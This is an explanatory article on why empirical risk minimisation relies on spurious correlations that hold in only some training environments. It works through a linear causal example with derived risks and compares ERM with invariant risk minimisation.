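# Why empirical risk minimisation fails when spurious correlations hold in only some environments

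## Empirical risk, environments and what can change between them

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way of fitting a predictor in machine learning, chooses the available predictor with the lowest average error on the training data. It works well when the predictor is used on cases that resemble the training data. The usual example of failure is a classifier for telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can classify nearly all its training pictures correctly by separating green landscapes from beige ones. It then labels a cow on a sandy beach "camel". The link between cows and grass is spurious, meaning that it helps in training but need not hold elsewhere.

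Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) present this case as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, but it is sometimes retold as a real one. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, credit Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) with training the cow-and-camel network. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery and colleagues actually ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger, which gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 in an alpine pasture and left the word out of its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea. Their main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A network trained on ten locations misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine locations absent from its training data. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to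 8% and 20%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations with most of the background gone. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and the scenery is probably only part of the cause.

Something similar happens with CLIP, a later family of models that match images with text. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal on which CLIP models do significantly worse when the background is unusual for the animal, as with a polar bear on grass. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that the drop doesn't by itself show that the models rely on backgrounds, because confusing closely related classes can also lower accuracy.

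### What ERM minimises, and what the guarantee covers

A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true target is $y$. For labels it might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for numerical targets the common choice is the squared error $(y - f(x))^2$. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on a case from the distribution $P$ of inputs $X$ and targets $Y$:

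$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute the risk directly. What a modeller does have is $n$ training examples, and the average loss on those is the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

ERM picks the predictor $\hat f$ that minimises $\hat R(f)$ over a class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear rules or all settings of a network's weights. Vapnik points out in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of ERM.

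Why should a low average on the sample mean a low risk? Vapnik's answer is a bound that covers every rule in the class at once, including whichever one ERM happens to pick. For classification with 0/1 loss, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$R_P(f) < \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln \eta}{n}}$$

Here $h$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have $h = 3$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.057 for 10,000 examples and about 0.007 for a million, so for a simple class the training error soon becomes a good guide to the risk. The bound is less informative for large networks. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds of this type can be valid yet numerically loose for models that fit their training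 data exactly.

A classifier can fail on beach pictures even when the bound is tight. The bound assumes that the examples are independent draws from $P$, and it limits the risk under that same $P$. Although it holds for any $P$, it gives no assurance about a second distribution. Suppose one training photograph in a thousand shows a cow on a beach. Getting every such picture wrong adds only 0.001 to a classifier's risk, so the guarantee can hold even if the classifier is useless on those pictures.

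### Environments, and what pooling throws away

An environment is a set of conditions under which people collect data, formally a joint distribution $P_e(X, Y)$. Much of the literature uses the term "domain" instead. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries et al., 2025) gives subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods as examples. In medical imaging, each hospital might be an environment, and in wildlife monitoring, each camera trap might be. A predictor $f$ has a separate risk $R_e(f)$ in each environment.

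When the training data come from several environments, ERM pools them. With $n_e$ examples from environment $e$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} n_e \hat R_e(f)$$

Empirical risk depends only on the total error across environments, weighted by each environment's share of the data. If two environments supply equal amounts of data, a rule with error rates of 2% and 18% scores the same as a rule with 10% in both.

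Pooling data from different environments also hides which correlations vary between them. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second. If the two sets contain equal numbers of cows, 85% of the pooled cows are on grass. The figure would be the same if the proportions were 85% in both countries, or 70% in one and 100% in the other. Someone who kept the sets separate could see that the proportion varies and suspect that it could differ more in other countries. They couldn't infer this from the pooled data without environment labels, which record where each example came from. Holding out a random tenth of the pooled data as a test set doesn't help, because about 85% of its cows will be on grass too.

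This happened with MNIST, a well-known benchmark of handwritten digits. The US standards institute NIST collected the digits from Census Bureau employees and then, as a deliberately hard test, from high school students in Maryland. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that an evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the students' writing significantly more difficult. MNIST's creators dealt with the mismatch by putting both groups of writers into both the training set and the test set. An MNIST score therefore doesn't measure how well a classifier trained only on the employees' digits reads the students' digits. About 25 years later, *Cold Case* (2019) had to reconstruct the original processing to trace each digit back to its writer.

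Mixing the writers was reasonable if the finished system would be used on the same mixture. But Arjovsky and colleagues write that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and the next batch of forms may come entirely from students.

### A change in the inputs, or a change in the relation

Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

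$P(X)$ describes which inputs occur and how often, and $P(Y \mid X)$ describes how the target is distributed given the input. (The joint distribution can also be factored as $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends when the target causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.) Vapnik assumes that $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ are both "fixed but unknown", but either can change between environments.

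In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The images look different, but the rule for labelling them is the same. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. The chapter's example is that soft drinks have different names in different parts of the United States. Some writers use "concept shift" only when the meaning of a label changes, as it does here, while others use it for any change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

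When the target is a number, the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average target among cases whose input is $x$, and it is the best prediction from $x$ under squared error. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and the variance of $Y$ around its conditional expectation is the error that remains even with the best predictor. A regression coefficient is the number by which a linear predictor multiplies an input, so it is how much the prediction changes when that input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If the conditional expectation differs between two environments, a linear predictor will often need different coefficients in each.

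The kind of shift in the cow-on-the-beach example depends on what $X$ is. If $X$ is the whole photograph, the relation between $X$ and the label hasn't changed, because people would call the animal a cow on grass or on sand. Only the frequency of such pictures differs. If $X$ is just the background colour, the relation does change, because the probability of "cow" given beige differs between a coast with cattle and a collection of desert photographs.

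The same ambiguity appears in real data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied 169 pairs of environments in tabular data where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points from one to the other. In 87% of the pairs, changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ accounted for more than half of the fall. They expect such changes to be rarer in image tasks, where people assign the label by looking at the input, whereas a table usually leaves out things that affect the outcome. In one case, a model trained on California census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding a column for how well each person speaks English shrank the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1, so much of the apparent change in how income depends on the inputs was due to a missing input.

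The distinction matters for ERM because more data solves one problem but may not solve the other. Ahuja and colleagues show that under covariate shift, ERM approaches the right predictor as the sample grows. In the models they study where a feature is an effect of the target, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM still uses that feature even with infinite data. The result for covariate shift depends on the training inputs covering the later ones. If no training picture shows a cow on sand, the training distribution doesn't determine what the label of such a picture should be, and predictors that disagree about it can have identical risk. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the corresponding formal point that the usual measure of change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is ill-defined where the inputs of two environments don't overlap.

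### Doing well on average, or in the worst case

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting well in environments whose distribution differs from that of the training data. "Predicting well" has two common readings, which Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set side by side. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of environments that might come up and $Q$ a distribution saying how likely each one is. The average-case and worst-case problems are

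$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}\,[R_e(f)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_f\; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

Average risk and worst-case risk can rank the same two predictors in opposite orders. For example, across ten equally likely hospitals, rule A might have a 5% error rate in nine and 50% in the tenth, while rule B has 12% in all ten. Rule A then has the lower average risk, 9.5% against 12%, but its worst-case risk is 50%, compared with 12% for rule B.

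Both readings have drawbacks. A predictor can do well on average and still give terrible results at the tenth hospital. Guarding against the worst case tends to produce overcautious predictors, so Eastwood and colleagues propose a compromise that requires the predictor to do well in a randomly drawn environment with some chosen probability, such as 90%. The worst-case problem also cannot be solved unless $\mathcal{E}$ is limited. If the set includes an environment where the inputs look the same but every cat is labelled a dog, no training method can prepare for it.

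One way to limit the set is to minimise the largest risk among the training environments. Freni and colleagues prove that this is also the largest risk over all mixtures of the training distributions. Mixing a country with 80% of its cows on grass and one with 90% can produce any percentage in between, but not a country where most cows stand on sand. Another problem is that, with squared error, an environment can have the highest risk simply because its targets are noisy. It then determines the maximum even though no predictor could do much better there. Some researchers therefore compare regret, the risk in excess of the best achievable in each environment.

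*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) suggests that the choice between average and worst case may matter less than it seems. Its error bounds for the two are lowest at the same strength of regularisation (the penalty on complicated models), so a strategy that works for one should also work for the other. But this result is about upper bounds and how complex a model to allow, and the ranking of rules A and B can still reverse between the average and the worst case.

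ERM is much closer to the average-case problem. If the training environments are numerous, contribute similar amounts of data and come from the same $Q$ as the future ones, the pooled training error estimates the average in the first formula. It does not estimate the maximum. Two researchers can therefore test the same ERM predictor on the same new environments and reach opposite conclusions, because one reports the mean result and the other reports the worst.

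## A linear example: how the best coefficients move with the noise level

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the failure with a model of three variables, small enough to solve by hand:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. Each equation defines the variable on its left in terms of its causes, so $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ with a linear rule, under squared error.

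As a rough analogy, let $X_1$ be the heater setting in a room, $Y$ the room's temperature and $X_2$ the reading of a wall thermometer, each measured as a difference from its average. $N_Y$ then represents the effects of draughts and sunshine, and $N_2$ represents the thermometer's errors. Anyone who wanted to know the temperature would look at the thermometer as well as the heater setting, and in most rooms they would be right to do so.

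The environments differ in the noise level $\sigma^2$. A higher $\sigma^2$ means more varied heater settings and stronger draughts, but the variance of the thermometer's errors is always 1. At every noise level, the average of $Y$ among cases with $X_1 = x$ is $x$. This makes $X_1$ a stable feature, one whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. $X_2$ is the spurious feature, although it follows $Y$ closely in training. The causal rule is $\hat Y = X_1$, with a coefficient of 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$.

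### The three regressions

For a single input with mean zero, the best coefficient is the covariance of the input and the target divided by the variance of the input. The model's equations give

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1) = \sigma^2, \quad \mathrm{Var}(X_2) = 2\sigma^2 + 1, \quad \mathrm{Cov}(X_1, Y) = \sigma^2, \quad \mathrm{Cov}(X_2, Y) = 2\sigma^2$$

Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone therefore gives a coefficient of $\sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 1$, which is the causal rule. Its error is $N_Y$, so its risk is $\sigma^2$.

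Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ alone gives

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 + 1} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tfrac12}$$

The coefficient is 0.952 at $\sigma^2 = 10$, a little below 1 because a high reading is usually part high temperature and part thermometer error. It falls to 0.167 at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

For the regression on both inputs, it helps to subtract $X_1$ from everything:

$$Y - X_1 = N_Y, \qquad X_2 - X_1 = N_Y + N_2$$

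Any linear rule in $X_1$ and $X_2$ is also a linear rule in $X_1$ and $X_2 - X_1$, so the subtraction loses nothing. Since $X_1$ is independent of both noise terms, it can't help to predict $N_Y$. What remains is a regression of $N_Y$ on $N_Y + N_2$, whose coefficient is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + 1)$. Adding $X_1$ back gives

$$\hat Y = X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}(X_2 - X_1) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

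The rule starts from the heater setting and moves a fraction of the way toward the thermometer reading. Its risk is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, the lowest any predictor can reach from these two inputs when the noise level is known.

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficients at every noise level. Arjovsky and colleagues call this an invariant correlation, and they point out that invariance isn't enough to make a rule useful. A rule that uses no inputs is also invariant, because it predicts zero in every environment, but it predicts poorly.

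### Why $X_2$ gets more weight as $Y$ gets noisier

When draughts are strong, the heater setting $X_1$ is a poor guide to the temperature $Y$. The thermometer responds to the temperature after the draughts have acted, so its reading $X_2$ includes their effect, plus an error of variance 1. As $\sigma^2$ rises, this error stays the same size while the error in $X_1$ grows. A larger share of the difference between $X_1$ and $X_2$ then comes from the draught noise $N_Y$, so the best rule moves its prediction further from $X_1$ towards $X_2$.

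Giving the noise of $Y$ and the noise of $X_2$ separate variances, $s_Y$ and $s_2$, makes this clearer. The same derivation then yields

$$\hat Y = \frac{s_2}{s_Y + s_2}\,X_1 + \frac{s_Y}{s_Y + s_2}\,X_2, \qquad \text{with risk } \frac{s_Y\, s_2}{s_Y + s_2}$$

The weight on each input is proportional to the error variance of the other. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the same weights for a version of the model in which each variable has its own noise level. They call their symbols standard deviations, but the formulas hold only for variances. The weights do not depend on the variance of $X_1$. In the original example, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of both $N_1$ and $N_Y$, but only its effect on $N_Y$ changes the coefficients. Doubling both $s_Y$ and $s_2$ would leave the coefficients unchanged.

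If $s_2$ is much larger than $s_Y$, the formula gives $X_2$ a weight close to zero, so ERM barely uses the spurious feature. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) points out that some versions of the standard synthetic test fall into this range. In those versions, ERM can appear to ignore the spurious feature because the feature is too noisy to be worth using.

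Trained classifiers show a similar effect when the labels get noisier. In the text classifiers of *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), raising the rate of label noise without changing the shortcut made ERM rely more on the shortcut, and performance collapsed on test data where the shortcut's correlation was reversed. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that label noise raises the error much more on minority groups, where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, than on majority groups, where it agrees. The mechanism there is partly different, since it involves the size of the weights a classifier needs to fit wrong labels. Collecting more data also lowered all the test errors in that study, whereas the coefficients in the linear example are already the ones ERM would find with unlimited data.

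### What pooling does to the coefficients

Arjovsky and colleagues take two training environments, with noise levels of 10 and 20. Suppose that each supplies half of the data.

| Training data | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2 = 10$ only | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| $\sigma^2 = 20$ only | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Both, pooled equally | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

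For least squares, the pool is equivalent to a single environment with $\sigma^2 = 15$. Least squares uses only the average squares and products of the variables, each of which, in this model, is a constant plus a multiple of $\sigma^2$, so averaging them over the two environments is the same as averaging the noise levels. If 90% of the data came from the first environment, the pool would be equivalent to an environment with $\sigma^2 = 11$.

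The pooled rule's risk is close to the minimum in both training environments. It is 0.918 at $\sigma^2 = 10$, against a minimum of 0.909, and 0.957 at $\sigma^2 = 20$, against a minimum of 0.952. The causal rule's risk on the pooled data is 15, sixteen times the pooled rule's, so no one comparing average errors would choose it. A nonlinear predictor could use the size of the inputs to guess which environment a case came from, but its weight on $X_2$ would still lie between 0.909 and 0.952.

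Minimising the larger of the two training risks slightly increases the reliance on $X_2$. The noisier environment has the larger risk, so the solution is the rule fitted to $\sigma^2 = 20$, with a weight of 0.952 on $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, robust objectives of this kind amount to reweighting the training environments. In this example, any reweighting gives an average $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20, so the weight on $X_2$ is still large.

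ERM can do badly in a quiet environment even when that environment supplies half of the training data, because the noisy half dominates the average noise level. If half of the data has $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and half has $\sigma^2 = 20$, the average $\sigma^2$ is 10.05 and the weight on $X_2$ is 0.91. The resulting risk in the quiet half is 0.83, although 0.091 is possible there. Fitting the two environments separately would show that the weight on $X_2$ changes between them.

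### When only the noise level changes

Eastwood and colleagues work out the risk of any linear rule in this model. With weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and $s_1$ for the variance of $X_1$, it is

$$(\beta_1 + \beta_2 - 1)^2 s_1 + (1 - \beta_2)^2 s_Y + \beta_2^2\, s_2$$

The pooled rule's weights, 1/16 and 15/16, add up to 1, so the first term vanishes. With $s_2 = 1$, its risk at noise level $\sigma^2$ is

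$$\frac{\sigma^2}{256} + \frac{225}{256} \approx 0.0039\,\sigma^2 + 0.879$$

The table compares this with the causal rule, with the best rule for each noise level and with guessing zero every time.

| $\sigma^2$ | Pooled rule | Causal rule | Best attainable | Always guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.2 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.76 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 15 | 0.94 | 30 |
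| 100 | 1.27 | 100 | 0.99 | 200 |

Moving from $\sigma^2 = 15$ to $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ lowers the pooled rule's error slightly, from 0.94 to 0.88, but that error is now almost ten times the best possible and more than four times that of guessing zero. In a room with steady heating and no draughts, the temperature hardly moves, so a rule that puts 94% of its weight on the thermometer mostly reproduces the thermometer's errors. Anyone who monitored the error alone, without knowing how predictable the new environment was, would not notice the problem.

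The pooled and causal rules have equal risk at $\sigma^2 = 15/17$, or about 0.88, and the causal rule is better only below this value. Both training levels are more than ten times higher. Which rule is better depends only on the ratio of the noise variances of $Y$ and $X_2$, $s_Y$ and $s_2$. The pooled rule does worse when $s_2 > \frac{17}{15} s_Y$, which can happen because $Y$ has become less noisy or $X_2$ has become noisier. At $\sigma^2 = 15$, the noise variance of $X_2$ would have to rise from 1 to more than 17 for the causal rule to be better.

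Changes in the noise level of $Y$ are therefore a weak argument for the causal rule. If $\sigma^2$ can be anything from 0 to 20, the pooled rule's worst-case risk is 0.96 and the causal rule's is 20. The pooled rule also has the smaller maximum regret, 0.88 compared with 19. The causal rule does better only when risk is measured as a multiple of the best attainable risk. That multiple grows without limit for the pooled rule as $\sigma^2$ approaches 0, but is at most 21 for the causal rule in this range.

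Lu and colleagues let all three noise variances range between zero and a common maximum $M$, and conclude that only the regression on $X_1$ will generalise well. That conclusion needs qualifying, because stable coefficients don't guarantee the lowest worst-case risk when only the noise changes and its variance is bounded. The regression on $X_1$ is the only one whose coefficients don't need to change, but its worst-case risk over that range of variances is $M$, compared with $0.88M$ for the pooled rule and $0.5M$ for a rule that gives each input a weight of one half.

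### When $X_2$ itself changes

The case for the causal rule is much stronger when the equation for $X_2$ can change. Arjovsky and colleagues define an intervention as replacing one or more of the model's equations. They allow any intervention on $X_1$ and $X_2$, including holding $X_2$ constant. They also let the noise variance of $Y$ vary within a finite range, but the average of $Y$ given its causes must stay the same, since otherwise even the causal rule would be wrong.

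The noise level in the following table stays at 15, so only the behaviour of $X_2$ differs from the pooled training data. The last column gives the risk of the best rule one could choose knowing about the change.

| Behaviour of $X_2$ | Pooled rule | Causal rule | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ + noise, as in training | 0.94 | 15 | 0.94 |
| Fixed at 0 | 28.2 | 15 | 15 |
| Unrelated noise of variance 31 | 55.4 | 15 | 15 |
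| $-Y$ + noise | 109.9 | 15 | 0.94 |
| Fixed at 10 | 116.1 | 15 | 15 |

The causal rule never looks at $X_2$, so its risk stays at 15 throughout. The pooled rule's figures take a little more work.

If the thermometer sticks at 0, the pooled rule predicts $X_1/16$. Its error is $\tfrac{15}{16}X_1 + N_Y$, with variance $13.2 + 15 = 28.2$. This is hardly better than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 30 at this noise level. The pooled rule relies mostly on $X_2$, so it makes little use of $X_1$ even though the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ has not changed.

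Suppose that the thermometer hangs in a different building. Its readings have the same variance as before, $2 \times 15 + 1 = 31$, but they are unrelated to this room. They add $(15/16)^2 \times 31 = 27.2$ to the previous risk, which brings it to 55.4 and makes the pooled rule much worse than guessing zero. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) derives a general version of this sum. When the spurious feature is no longer related to the target, the squared error is the error of the predictor averaged over that feature plus the variation that the feature causes in the predictions. Here those parts are 28.2 and 27.2. Removing the second part would still leave the risk well above 15, because averaging over $X_2$ doesn't restore the weight that $X_1$ lost in training.

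*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) makes a related point about linear regression with many inputs. When the spurious and core features are independent in the test data, a stronger learned link between the spurious feature and the output does more harm.

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, ran this kind of test on a larger version of the example, with five causes and five effects of the target. They trained ERM on 10,000 examples from each of three environments and then shuffled the effects at random across the test examples. Their reference model was trained on data with the effects already shuffled, so it had learned to ignore them. In the quietest environment ERM had an error of 1.62, against 0.05 for the reference model. In the two noisier environments the errors were 14.25 against 11.27 and 24.22 against 19.93.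 (The paper lists the noise variances as 0.1, 1.5 and 2, but the reference errors grow with the squares of those numbers, so they are probably standard deviations.)

ERM's error was about 30 times the reference in the quiet environment and roughly a quarter above it in the others. The three-variable model has the same pattern with different proportions. If $X_2$ becomes unrelated noise with its usual variance, the pooled rule's risk is 12 times the causal rule's at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and 3.7 times at $\sigma^2 = 15$. The thermometer's errors don't shrink in a quiet environment, so relying on an irrelevant thermometer raises the risk by a larger factor there.

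A reversed thermometer, which falls as the room warms, does even more damage. The pooled rule's error is then

$$\tfrac{30}{16}\,X_1 + \tfrac{31}{16}\,N_Y - \tfrac{15}{16}\,N_2$$

and the variance of this is 109.9. No information has disappeared in this case. Flipping the sign of the weight on $X_2$ would bring the risk back to 0.94, and the causal rule, at 15, is far from the best attainable. It is simply the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which way the thermometer runs.

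Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a reversal in a slightly different model, where the spurious feature shares a hidden cause with the target instead of being an effect of it. ERM's error after the reversal was about 18 times its training error, and larger samples didn't reduce the ratio. The corresponding ratio here is 117, but such ratios depend heavily on how well the spurious feature predicts in training. Fokoué's comparison model, which dropped the spurious feature, had a ratio of only 1.06. But it was also given the hidden cause as an input, which ERM did not have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the spurious feature.

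Finally, suppose $X_2$ can be stuck at any constant $k$. The pooled rule's risk is then $28.2 + 0.88k^2$, which grows without limit as $k$ moves away from zero. Arjovsky and colleagues use the example $k = 10^6$, which gives a risk of about $9 \times 10^{11}$. The same argument rules out any nonzero weight on $X_2$. Setting $X_1$ to extreme values rules out any weight on $X_1$ other than 1, because the error would contain a multiple of $X_1$. Only the causal rule therefore has a finite worst-case risk. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Meinshausen with the general linear result that the causal predictor is the only one that minimises worst-case risk when interventions of arbitrary strength can act on every variable except the target.

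"Arbitrary strength" is a demanding condition, and the pooled rule can still have the lower risk after smaller changes. Suppose that the thermometer registers only a fraction $k$ of each change in temperature, so that $X_2 = kY + N_2$. At $\sigma^2 = 15$ and $k = 0.5$, the pooled rule's risk is 8.4, compared with 15 for the causal rule. The causal rule does better only when $k$ falls below about 0.30. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, noting that a small shift may not remove the advantage of a predictor that uses spurious correlations. In their linear simulation, a regression on all features beat a regression on the causal feature alone when the non-causal relation was unchanged, and lost when its sign flipped.

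According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test on new environments can reliably show whether a model has learned causal features only when the non-causal correlation reverses or its signal becomes weak enough relative to its noise. Many popular benchmarks contain no such shift, according to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*

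### When $X_2$ is informative in only part of the training data

So far $X_2$ has been informative in all of the training data. Suppose instead that it equals $Y + N_2$ in a fraction $p$ of the cases and is unrelated noise of variance 31 in the rest, with $\sigma^2 = 15$ throughout. The average products that involve $X_2$ shrink in proportion to $p$: the average of $X_1X_2$ is $15p$ and that of $X_2Y$ is $30p$. The averages of $X_1^2$, $X_2^2$ and $X_1Y$ stay at 15, 31 and 15. The least-squares weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ then solve

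$$15\beta_1 + 15p\,\beta_2 = 15, \qquad 15p\,\beta_1 + 31\beta_2 = 30p$$

The solution is

$$\beta_1 = \frac{465 - 450p^2}{465 - 225p^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{225p}{465 - 225p^2}$$

| $p$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk where $X_2$ is informative | Risk where it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.8 | 37.1 |
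| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 52.9 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.94 | 55.4 |

Mixed data reduce the weight on $X_2$, but the weight reaches zero only at $p = 0$, because using any remaining correlation lowers the average error. Still, with $p = 0.5$, the risk where the link is absent is only 17.6, compared with 15 for the causal rule, and the risk where the link holds is about half the causal rule's. One uninformative case in ten lowers the risk where the link is absent from 55.4 to 37.1, while one in a hundred lowers it only to 52.9.

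Reversed cases reduce the weight on $X_2$ more than unrelated cases do. If $X_2$ is $Y + N_2$ in 90% of the training data and $-Y + N_2$ in the other 10%, the correlations partly cancel, and the formulas above give the same weights as for $p = 0.8$, which are 0.55 on $X_1$ and 0.56 on $X_2$. The risk is 3.4 in the majority and 52.1 in the minority, which averages to 8.3. The causal rule has a risk of 15 in both groups, which is better for the minority but worse on average, so ERM doesn't choose it. If the two kinds of case were equally common, the correlations would cancel completely and ERM would learn the causal rule without any environment labels.

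Fokoué ran a classification version of this, with shape as the stable feature and colour as the spurious one. Colour agreed with the label with probability $p$ in the training set and $1 - p$ in the test set. As $p$ increased from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's training accuracy rose towards 99% and its test accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both sets.

A nonlinear predictor can handle the mixture of informative and unrelated readings somewhat better. Its best prediction is

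$$\hat Y = X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}\,q\,(X_2 - X_1)$$

where $q$ is the probability, given the values of both inputs, that $X_2$ is informative in the case at hand. If the reading is wildly out of line with the heater setting, $q$ is close to zero and the prediction is almost exactly $X_1$, so a thermometer stuck at $10^6$ would do no harm. But unrelated readings with a variance of 31 mostly look ordinary. With $p = 0.9$, a case in which both inputs are near their averages has a $q$ of about 0.93, and the prediction follows $X_2$ whether or not the thermometer is in the right building.

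## The general argument, premise by premise

The thermometer example is a special case of an argument that applies to ERM in general. It has four premises:

1. With enough data and a rich enough model, ERM approaches the best predictor for the pooled training distribution.
2. That predictor uses every feature that adds information about the target.
3. Some of this information comes from a relation that differs between environments.
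4. The new environment changes the relation by enough to cost more than the feature gained in training.

If all four premises are true, a predictor restricted to stable features would do better than ERM in the new environment. The first two are mathematical and hold under conditions that one can state before seeing any data. The third and fourth are claims about the world, true of some datasets and false of others. The fourth also requires someone to decide which environments count and how to weigh their results.

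### Premise 1: ERM approaches the best predictor for the pool

Let $f^*$ be the predictor with the lowest risk on the pooled distribution. A trained predictor can do badly in a new environment because the sample was too small to bring it close to $f^*$, or because $f^*$ itself does badly there. More data from the pooled distribution help only with the first problem. They bring the trained predictor closer to $f^*$, but they don't change $f^*$, which depends only on the distribution.

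Ahuja and colleagues use a standard result on how fast ERM gets there. Suppose that the model class contains $|\mathcal{H}|$ predictors and that the loss never exceeds $L$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ERM's risk on the pool is within $\nu$ of the lowest in the class once the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

With a million predictors, $L = 1$ and $\nu = \delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 56,000 examples. Like Vapnik's bound, this guarantee covers only the training distribution.

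They mainly ask whether a method that uses environment labels learns more than ERM from the same data. They compare ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed. IRM looks for a representation of the inputs (a set of features computed from them) on which a single predictor is optimal in every training environment.

Under covariate shift, neither method is clearly better. Both converge to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, which is the right predictor in every environment, and they need similar amounts of data. IRM's sample requirement has a 4 where ERM's has a 2, which adds about 2,200 examples in the case above. IRM also has a second condition, which doesn't depend on the size of the class.

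ERM and IRM converge to different predictors when the inputs include an effect of the target, or a variable that shares a hidden cause with the target. In linear and polynomial models, ERM keeps using that variable, while IRM gets close to the predictor that ignores it, provided the training environments are varied and numerous enough. This condition is demanding, because the number of environments in Ahuja and colleagues' proof grows like $n^p$ for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs.

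They tested the theory on coloured versions of the MNIST digits. The task is to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), and each picture is red or green. In the version closest to the thermometer example, the colour is an effect of the label. It matches the label in 90% and 80% of pictures in the two training environments but in only 10% in the test environment. Three other versions produce the association between colour and label in other ways. The table gives the percentage error rates in the test environment.

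| How colour and label become associated | ERM, 1,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 | IRM, 1,000 | IRM, 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of pictures (covariate shift) | 47.3 | 8.2 | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| Colour is an effect of the label | 78.0 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 32.8 |
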